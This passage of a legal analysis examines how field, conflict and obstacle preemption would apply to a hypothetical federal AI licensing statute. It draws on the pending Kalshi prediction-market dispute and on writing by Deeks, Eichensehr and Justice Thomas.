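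The dispute has reached the Supreme Court, where three petitions were pending according to Garman's *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*. In November, Vladeck (2026) wrote in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that the justices would soon have to step in. He also noted that the CFTC had sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, a day before Utah prosecutors charged the company with felonies. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Court has agreed to hear the dispute. A decision on field preemption would be the best available guide to how the Court would read an AI licensing law, though the Court might decide only what counts as a swap.

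### Conflict preemption as the other route

Under Statute B, ordinary conflict preemption would defeat a state ban on a model that the agency had specifically found safe enough to deploy, so a developer challenging such a ban might not need to show that Congress had occupied the field.

Conflict preemption would usually leave in place state duties that duplicate federal ones, and the publication and audit duties would mostly stand until the agency made a decision that they contradicted. A developer would also have to sue over each duty in each state, citing a specific federal rule or decision each time. Field preemption would displace all three state laws at once, along with any that other states passed later.

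Obstacle preemption could displace nearly as much state law as field preemption if a judge describes Congress's purpose so broadly that almost any extra state duty becomes an obstacle to it. Deeks and Eichensehr acknowledge that it could even displace more, because a court could define a field very narrowly. They call this "garden patch preemption".

Justice Thomas rejects inferring preemption from a statute's broad purposes, but he has suggested another way for a license to displace state law. In the Phenergan case, he wrote that a state law might directly conflict with federal law if it forbids something that federal law gives a person the right to do, even if the person could obey both laws by not doing it. If Congress wrote Statute B so that a license gave its holder a right to deploy the model, a state ban on deployment would conflict with federal law under this reasoning. State duties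 to publish, submit to an audit or report an incident would not, since a developer could comply with them and still deploy.

Deeks and Eichensehr urge judges who must strike down a state law to use the narrowest theory that resolves the case, which is usually conflict preemption rather than field preemption. Many judges would do so anyway, as the Supreme Court did in the Burma case. The first developer to challenge a state law under a new federal license might therefore win on a specific conflict, without the court deciding whether Congress had occupied the field. That question could stay open for years, until a state enforced a rule so consistent with federal law that only field preemption could defeat it.
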